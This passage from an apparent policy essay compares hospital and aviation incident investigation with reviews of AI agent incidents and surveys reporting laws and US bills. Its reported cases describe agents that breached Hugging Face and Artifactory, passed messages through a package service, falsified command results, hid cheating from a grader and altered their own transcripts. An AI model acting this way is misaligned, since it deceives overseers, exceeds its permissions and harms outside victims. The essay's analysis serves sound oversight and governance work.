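*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes an error that happened twice at the same hospital. A patient having routine cataract surgery received the wrong lens because an assistant had brought a second lens into the operating room and the double check failed. The hospital responded with measures that all relied on someone being careful: a new protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, another surgeon there chose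 the wrong lens for another patient.

Peerally's paper is a critique rather than a trial, but its explanations fit several of the AI cases. Investigators face fixed deadlines (60 days in the UK and 45 in the US when the paper was written), so finishing the report can become the goal. Local staff usually lead the inquiry and may stop looking once they find a cause that suits everyone or that the organisation feels able to fix. Some causes lie with suppliers the hospital does not control, a problem Irregular's customers also had. According to estimates cited in the paper, hospitals carry out only 45 to 70 per cent of the recommended actions.

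Root cause analysis may work better on frequent events that resemble one another. Britain required one for every bloodstream infection with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, as part of a national programme that *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* calls successful. The programme included other measures, so its success does not show how much the reviews contributed. The same article describes a hospital that tried to copy the method, where front-line staff did not take responsibility for the reviews and none took place until the infection-control team ran them. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on community mental health services, reports criticism that root cause analysis is unsuited to rare, complex events such as suicides. On this evidence, reviewers would have an easier task with agents that delete databases than with an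 attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### Weak and strong corrective actions

The US Department of Veterans Affairs ranks corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Reminders, training, warnings and new policies rank as weak. Software changes, extra staff and checklists are intermediate. Strong actions make the error difficult or impossible, for example by giving tubes connectors that fit only the correct device. The *Action Hierarchy Tool*, the Canadian Medical Protective Association's copy of this ranking, also lists practical involvement by senior leaders as a strong action.

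The same reasoning can be applied to agents, although nobody appears to have tested the ranking there.

| Action after an agent incident | Closest hospital category | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Remind dispatchers to read every alert | Training or policy | Weak |
| Tell the agent in its prompt not to delete live data | New policy | Weak |
| Have a colleague look over the agent's proposed change | Double check | Weak |
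| Have two people assess the change separately, then compare answers | Redundancy | Intermediate |
| Put a second dispatcher on the night shift | More staff | Intermediate |
| Add a monitor that alerts staff to unusual agent behaviour | Software improvement | Intermediate |
| Block more than 20 cancellations an hour until a person approves | Forced limit | Strong |
| Give the agent a test database with no route to live data | Forced limit | Strong |

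CMPA's table classes a double check (one person checking another's calculation) as weak and redundancy (two nurses calculating a dose independently) as intermediate. The difference matters for companies that rely on peer review, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage. A reviewer who starts from the agent's proposal can easily accept its mistake, and is more likely to notice a difference after working out the right change before seeing the proposal.

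Retraining a model is hard to place in the ranking, which rates training as weak for people because they forget it and new staff arrive without it. Neither problem affects a retrained model, since every copy has the same training. But a model can still behave differently in situations its training did not cover. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by running the model many times, so they should judge retraining by the measured failure rate. By that standard, Anthropic's newer models improved on Mythos 5 but still needed a block on internet access.

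The ranking is based mainly on safety engineering and expert judgement. Its logic is persuasive, because a limit in code works whether or not anyone is paying attention. But no trial has shown that hospitals which choose stronger actions have fewer repeats, and a strong action aimed at the wrong cause would achieve nothing.

Organisations also find strong actions harder to finish. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* (2024) tracked 148 corrective actions until 2023. The actions came from 67 safety events at a US teaching hospital in 2020 and 2021.

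| Strength | Actions chosen | Share completed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 84 | 97.6% |
| Intermediate | 36 | 80.6% |
| Strong | 15 | 73.3% |

The researchers could not rank 13 of the actions by strength. The hospital completed about 90 per cent of those they could rank, but two thirds of the completed actions were weak and only 11 were strong. The study measured completion, not recurrence, so it does not show how many incidents the 11 strong actions prevented.

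Several bodies have made sensible but untested recommendations to counter this tendency. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) asks reviewers to find at least one strong or intermediate action for every cause and to present each action to a senior leader for approval. They then give each action a named owner and a deadline. If the leader refuses an action, the reviewers record the reason, which could protect staff from scapegoating. If the parcel company's managers had refused to pay for a limit on cancellations, the next reviewers would find the refusal in writing. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), written for hospital risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days and a check that the changes have lasted 12 to 18 months.

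### Why more reports can be a good sign

A fall in the number of incidents staff report can be misleading evidence that an organisation's reviews work. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, compared eight nursing units in two hospitals. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer medication errors, but units whose nurses rated their managers and working relationships more highly had more recorded errors.

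The records included only errors that someone had reported or detected. A second researcher, who did not know the error counts, interviewed staff and found that nurses in some units discussed mistakes openly, while nurses in others expected punishment and kept quiet. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to report errors, not more prone to make them. This interpretation is plausible but unproven, because the study covered only eight units and had no count of unrecorded errors.

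The reversal can happen when teams report different shares of their errors. If one team makes 20 errors and reports 80 per cent of them, its manager sees 16. If another makes 40 and reports 20 per cent, its manager sees eight. The second team looks safer even though it made twice as many errors. A manager who rewards low numbers will teach the first team to report less.

Edmondson later studied what she called psychological safety, a shared belief that team members can admit mistakes or ask questions without being humiliated or punished. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, and teams that did more to learn performed better. In 2017 Frazier and colleagues pooled 136 samples and found that teams with more psychological safety also tended to share more information, learn more and perform better. These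 findings are correlations, so success may also make teams feel safer, and neither study measured accidents.

OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A rival AI company that reported five cases might have safer agents, or might have searched fewer records. Outsiders could find out which by searching comparable logs from both companies with the same method. They could also compare each company's reports of near misses and serious harms, because a company that reports serious harms but hardly any near misses is probably overlooking or withholding the smaller events.

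### Learning from accidents across an industry

Studies of whole industries come closer to measuring safety, because they count crashes and failed launches instead of test scores. Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) examined how US airlines' earlier accidents and incidents affected their later rates. Airlines whose earlier events had a wider variety of causes tended to have fewer accidents afterwards. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that varied causes push an airline to search more deeply and make it harder to settle on the pilot as the explanation. The benefit appeared mainly among specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology.

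Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and measured learning by whether later launches succeeded. The organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and the lessons from failures lasted longer. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned.

Two space shuttle flights show the danger of waiting for a large failure. In October 2002 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and hit a booster rocket. The strike exposed the hazard of falling foam and did almost no harm, but NASA kept flying after the mission succeeded. In January 2003 foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return and killed all seven astronauts. NASA then grounded the fleet for more than two years.

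Neither industry study isolates the effect of reviews. After a crash, an airline may also face new rules, frightened passengers and higher insurance costs, any of which could make it more careful. Accident rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year even if nobody changes anything, because the bad year was partly chance. But the airline study supports searching widely for causes, and both studies suggest that failures can make organisations safer.

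One AI company's disclosure can at least prompt another to look for incidents, as OpenAI's did with Anthropic. That improved detection, but it is too early to tell whether it reduced the number of incidents.

### How researchers could test reviews of AI agents

No published study appears to have measured whether post-incident reviews reduce incidents with AI agents. The companies have tested individual fixes, as OpenAI did when it replayed the breach against its new monitors. Such a replay can show whether the monitors would detect a known incident, but it doesn't measure whether the company will have fewer incidents the next year. Simply comparing incident numbers from the years before and after a review would not help much either, because developers replace their models every few months and customers give agents new tasks.

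A randomised trial could deal with both problems. Suppose a large company has 60 teams that each run their own agents. It could randomly assign 30 to continue with ordinary postmortems. The other 30 would have to adopt at least one strong action for every cause they identified, and an outsider would try to reproduce the failure 60 days later. Model updates would reach both groups at the same time. The trial would cover only minor incidents and near misses, since the company should fix a dangerous fault everywhere at once.

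The main outcome would be the number of repeats per 100,000 agent sessions. A repeat would be defined in advance as a new incident with the same contributing factor. Auditors who did not know which group a team was in would count repeats from the logs. Staff reports would be a separate measure, because a good review might lead staff to report more.

Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halved repeat rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need roughly 50 repeats in the ordinary group and 25 in the other. If ordinary teams had one repeat per 100,000 sessions, each group would need about five million sessions. A company with a million sessions a month, split equally between the groups, would need ten months, and longer if a few teams accounted for most of the incidents. Smaller companies would have to pool their data.

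Researchers could get a quicker but less realistic answer from a simulation. They could give two groups of reviewers the same incident records, ask each group for repairs, and test the repaired systems on scenarios neither group had seen. In the parcel case, one scenario might be a temperature feed that has stopped updating, which correcting the units alone would not fix. The simulation would not show whether managers would pay for the better repairs, or whether those repairs would still be in place a year later.

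## Laws and proposals for independent investigation

METR could examine the Hugging Face breach only within limits that OpenAI set. In aviation, laws establish in advance who investigates an accident, what evidence investigators can demand and how courts may use the results. Researchers, politicians and OpenAI's chief executive have all recommended copying at least part of this system for AI. Some jurisdictions already require AI companies to report certain incidents, but reporting an incident does not guarantee an independent investigation.

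### How aviation separates inquiry from blame

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains it. Under Annex 13, the only objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Each state must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator, and should keep court proceedings separate from the safety inquiry. States must also prevent records such as witness statements and cockpit recordings from being used for anything other than accident investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations.

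An investigator who doesn't have to assign blame has less reason to stop looking for causes after finding a pilot's error. But Annex 13 does not prevent a separate prosecution, and a witness cannot be sure whether the authority will disclose her statement.

In the United States, the NTSB can ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas for witnesses and records. This makes scapegoating harder, because a company cannot hand over video of an employee while withholding her managers' emails. The NTSB also bars lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers from acting for a party in its investigations. At Cruise, by contrast, a law firm conducted the main review.

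Federal law bars the use of the NTSB's analysis and finding of probable cause in damages suits. Claimants can still use its investigators' factual reports, and the bar does not apply to criminal cases. A company can therefore accept a system finding without giving claimants an official conclusion they can use against it in those suits. This reduces the legal exposure that made blaming one person cheaper in the earlier cost calculation.

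The third part of the American system protects individuals. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, and removes the names before sharing them. NASA runs it because people might not confide in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for a violation that it discovers by other means if the person:

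- broke the rule inadvertently
- did not commit a crime, cause an accident or show a lack of competence
- has had no violation in the past five years
- sent NASA a report within 10 days

The immunity is limited because the FAA can still record the violation. But the immunity gives someone who made an honest mistake a reason to describe it before anyone asks.

This scheme would do little for the parcel company's dispatcher, who has no licence to lose and is afraid of her employer. Many US airlines address that fear through separate agreements with the FAA and unions, which also restrict discipline by the airline. An equivalent for AI would have to restrict discipline by employers too.

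### What AI companies must report

California's SB 53 has whistleblower rules that cover some safety staff, and it also requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how companies can comply.

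| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Duty to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, any suitable authority | None |
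| New York, RAISE Act | Largely follows California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The company must document the incident and possible remedies |
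| EU code of practice | As in the Act, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | As in the Act | The company analyses the root cause and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

Companies that sign the European code must therefore review their own incidents, but no one else is required to review them. The European Commission can choose to demand documents from a developer and to evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. These enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

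### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the Centre for the Governance of AI. This is unsurprising given the wording of SB 53, because nobody died or was injured and the breach was far smaller than a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

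The category for deceptive models fits better, because some agents had falsified command results and tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader. ExploitGym tested hacking, not whether models would subvert OpenAI's own controls, so the law's exception for evaluations designed to provoke such deception might not apply. But a regulator would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company can reasonably argue that theft of code and credentials does not meet that standard. New York's law would probably give the same result.

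OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The code of practice fits the case better because it explicitly covers cyberattacks. How far the Act itself applies is less clear, since its duties concern models placed on the European market and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. GovAI points out that the European rules neither require an independent investigation nor require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

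OpenAI could easily have met all the numerical deadlines, since it linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and announced it the next day. Counted from 20 July, the deadlines would have fallen on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the European code and 4 August in California. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the case shows the need for better rules on sharing information. OpenAI's prompt announcement does not weaken that argument, because the company took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which would have missed all the standard deadlines had they applied.

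Reporting near misses could have made more difference. By 5 July, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over Artifactory. If OpenAI had been required to report this within 72 hours, a regulator would have known by 8 July, three days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The regulator might not have understood the report or acted in time, but it could have asked why OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July.

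### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief addresses several of these gaps. The cases from 2026 suggest what each recommendation could have changed.

| GovAI's recommendation | Where it could have mattered |
|---|---|
| Include near misses in mandatory reporting | The takeover of Artifactory in early July |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches |
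| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The unexplained decision to restart on 7 July |
| Make it easier to attribute agents reliably | The German wiki, where outsiders had to infer the developer from usernames and web traffic |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Test logs and message boards that a company might delete or overwrite |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Staff and companies that fear the legal consequences of reporting |
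| Require plans to fix failures, check the fixes and share lessons | OpenAI's shutdown tool and escalation rules, unfinished in August |

The second recommendation is especially important because many proposals assume that a model does harm after release. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for example, compares AI with civil nuclear power and aviation and calls for a legally mandated regime that would apply after deployment. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was still in testing.

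The first recommendation would need a careful threshold, because a network scan during a hacking test may mean nothing. If every blocked command counted as a near miss, regulators could face the same problem as the dispatcher with her 200 alerts. One workable threshold would be any unauthorised access to a system outside the test, even if it caused no damage. This would have covered Artifactory and excluded failed attempts, which companies could report voluntarily.

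### Who would investigate

Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, said in August that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" (LawAI, 2026). Arnold called for mandatory reporting with the ability to investigate serious incidents, and for more visibility into how companies use models internally. In September the institute called for a new federal investigative agency, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026).

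OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has endorsed the comparison with aviation. He told a conference on 15 September that some accidents were unavoidable with new technology and named the FAA and the NTSB as models, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). The NTSB investigates and recommends, while the FAA makes rules and can ground an aircraft. A company that wants both for AI would have to accept subpoenas and a regulator that could take its model out of service. In his reported remarks, Altman talked about learning quickly from accidents but did not say whether OpenAI would accept either power.

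The industry also has its own plan, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), to pass findings between companies. Sharing could stop one laboratory from repeating another's mistake. Four laboratories had breaches in Irregular's tests, and an early warning from one could have alerted the rest. But the exchange cannot pass on findings that members never made or chose to withhold. Other members would have learned from OpenAI's August report how agents used a package service as a message board, but not why staff let the tests continue.

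Members of Congress introduced several bills in the autumn of 2026. Only one would create an investigator.

| Bill | Introduced or announced | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | 3 September | Federal standards for securing agents, including tamper-proof logs; voluntary for most organisations |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | October | Liability for developers and operators whose agents hack others |
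| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | 10 November | Mandatory government review of powerful models before release |
| ROOT CAUSE Act (Luttrell and Torres) | 18 November | A National Cyber and AI Investigations Board |

The first of these bills comes closest to addressing the problem of evidence. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have a year to write the standards, and that federal contractors bidding for new work would face pressure to meet them. Tamper-proof logs would have helped METR, because agents had altered some of its transcripts. But the bill mainly concerns organisations that deploy agents, and better logs are of limited use to outsiders who have no right to read them. Gottheimer and Lawler's later bill, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews,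 CISA Resources*, would give the National Security Agency access to models before release, but that would not by itself lead to an inquiry after an incident.

The ROOT CAUSE Act follows the aviation model more closely. Its board could not regulate or punish anyone, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Members would vote on whether to open each investigation. The board would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, whereas the NTSB is an independent agency.

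The US Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022. The board had no subpoena power, but its 2024 report on a breach of Microsoft's email service still severely criticised the company's security culture. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating another series of intrusions. A board that investigates AI incidents would need protection from the government as well as from companies, especially when the victim is a public agency, as in Australia.

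None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. PYMNTS reported another proposal, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which concerns reporting high-risk incidents to the federal government. States could also act. The Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, has designed a framework for investigating AI incidents in Utah, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*. A state office would be quicker to set up than a federal agency, but it would probably struggle to afford engineers who can follow 1,200 agents.

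### Safe harbour and the people harmed

A safe harbour protects a company or person from some legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. The case for one is that companies know the most about their own failures and have a reason to keep quiet about them. The people who run the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, had hoped that companies would contribute to a shared body of records. According to an essay on the database's website, this has not happened in eight years, partly because a record of harm is also the starting point for a lawsuit.

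The argument against protecting companies is that it can harm their victims. A former Federal Trade Commission official explained at a panel, covered by Keith (2026) in *Panel*, that a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. In the Hugging Face case, the responders' advice of 27 June would be important evidence about precautions. If OpenAI could make that advice unusable in court by putting it in a report, Hugging Face would lose part of its case.

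American politicians are wary of such protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed a "liability exemption" for AI laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). A bill from Hawley and Murphy would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards against it (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Murphy spoke of prison for executives. Such a law would give companies a stronger reason to prevent breaches, but it would also make their staff more reluctant to talk after one.

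Much of this conflict depends on what the safe harbour protects. If it prevents victims from suing the company over the event, they lose the chance of compensation so that the company will be candid. A narrower rule would protect only statements and analysis prepared for the investigators, so victims could still sue and obtain the original logs, emails and alerts. This rule is the better choice, and it resembles the American rule for air accidents. A company would still have some reason to hold back, because claimants could learn from a candid report which emails to ask for.

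Even the narrower rule could encourage scapegoating if it protected only the company. The parcel company could file a protected report that blamed its dispatcher, then dismiss her. She might not be able to use the same report to show that her managers had refused to limit cancellations. The law should protect the company only if it protects employees who answer honestly, and should let employees use the report to defend themselves. A company that conceals or destroys evidence should lose its protection.

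Insurance could reduce the conflict further. Keith's panel discussed compulsory cover modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents. If insurers paid victims promptly without requiring proof of negligence, victims would depend less on the contents of the review. Payment would not satisfy people who want an admission of wrongdoing, and insurers would find it hard to price a risk with so little history.

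California's AB 316 bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion article in Common Dreams. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. A court would therefore have to consider what people decided about the agent, which blaming a "rogue" machine tends to obscure.

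### Voluntary and compelled access

Supporters of voluntary access can cite METR, which investigated when no US agency existed to do so. Companies may also give more help to investigators they have invited than to investigators they see as opponents. An organisation under subpoena usually responds through its lawyers, who have good reason to answer only the question asked.

But a company that grants access voluntarily can set its limits, and METR's terms excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident. Law enforcement can compel a company to disclose more, though usually in order to find a wrongdoer. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that it might have broken the law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would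 concentrate on people who build models intending to commit crimes. The FBI may therefore not investigate OpenAI at all, since nobody claims that the company intended its agents to attack Hugging Face.

A safety board with subpoena power could investigate without a company's permission and without bringing criminal charges. Aviation combines compulsory investigation of accidents with voluntary, confidential reports of smaller events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also considers mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels together. For AI, compulsion is most justified when an agent has harmed outsiders, because they never agreed to the risk and cannot negotiate access to the evidence. Voluntary channels suit an engineer who has seen something odd but cannot yet say whether it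 matters.

### Speed, completeness and publication

An early report can help other companies avoid the same mistake, but it may be wrong or incomplete, as METR's would have been if it had reported after its first visit. A later report may be more accurate, but the system may no longer be in use by then. Aviation handles this by publishing in stages. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible. The European code also provides for staged reporting, with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

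AI investigators could adopt shorter stages, for example a warning within days, an account of the agents' actions within six weeks, and findings on training and management within six months. Public attention could fade after the second stage, before the company has explained its managers' actions. A fixed date for the last report would make it harder to abandon.

Companies also have sound reasons to keep some details private. Attackers can use a full account of a breach to repeat it, and competitors can benefit from a description of training methods. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the public may see only the state's anonymised annual summaries. The exemption encourages reporting but makes it hard for outsiders to notice when a company keeps blaming its contractors.

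Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, another opinion article, argues that public reports can protect sensitive details and still reveal the lessons others need. This is usually possible when reporting on management decisions. OpenAI could explain who approved the restart on 7 July, and on what information, without disclosing anything about its models. Disputes will arise over material such as chains of thought, so it matters who decides what to withhold. OpenAI decided which quotations METR could print. The NTSB can publish even trade secrets when public safety requires it, after giving the owner a chance to comment. An AI investigator should have the same final say, but should have to delay publishing details of any flaw that others have not yet fixed.

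### Where the analogy with aviation fails

Airlines fly thousands of aircraft of a few common types, so a cracked part on one can lead to inspections of all the others. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and each trains its own, so a finding about how OpenAI's rewards encouraged persistence may not apply to a competitor's model. Findings about a model's surroundings probably apply more widely, because many companies use similar package services, credentials and testing contractors.

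Models also change much faster than aircraft. In the time the NTSB took to report on the Tempe crash, an AI developer might replace its main model several times. OpenAI had already deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack by the time METR investigated. Investigators of AI incidents would therefore need the law to require companies to preserve a model's logs and a copy of the model that investigators can run securely. Investigators should also direct more of their recommendations at permissions, monitoring and the authority to stop a test, which outlast any particular model.

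Air crash investigators also depend on manufacturers, but they can send a broken part to another laboratory. To read the evidence, METR relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. A public investigator could reduce this dependence by keeping its own computers and several models from different developers. That would be expensive, and the developers would still have to supply the models. Some of OpenAI's agents also interfered with their own recordings, which flight recorders do not do.

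An air accident is usually obvious, whereas nobody may notice that an agent has broken into a server. A law that starts an inquiry when a company reports an incident would therefore also have to make companies search their records regularly.

Aviation also has a treaty for accidents that cross borders. Under Annex 13, the state where an accident happens normally leads the inquiry, and the states that designed and built the aircraft have a right to take part. No such agreement covers AI agents. When an American company's agent entered an Australian government portal, Australia had no established right to the company's logs and had to plan its own new rules. A US national investigator would have helped Australia only if the United States had chosen to open the case and share the evidence.
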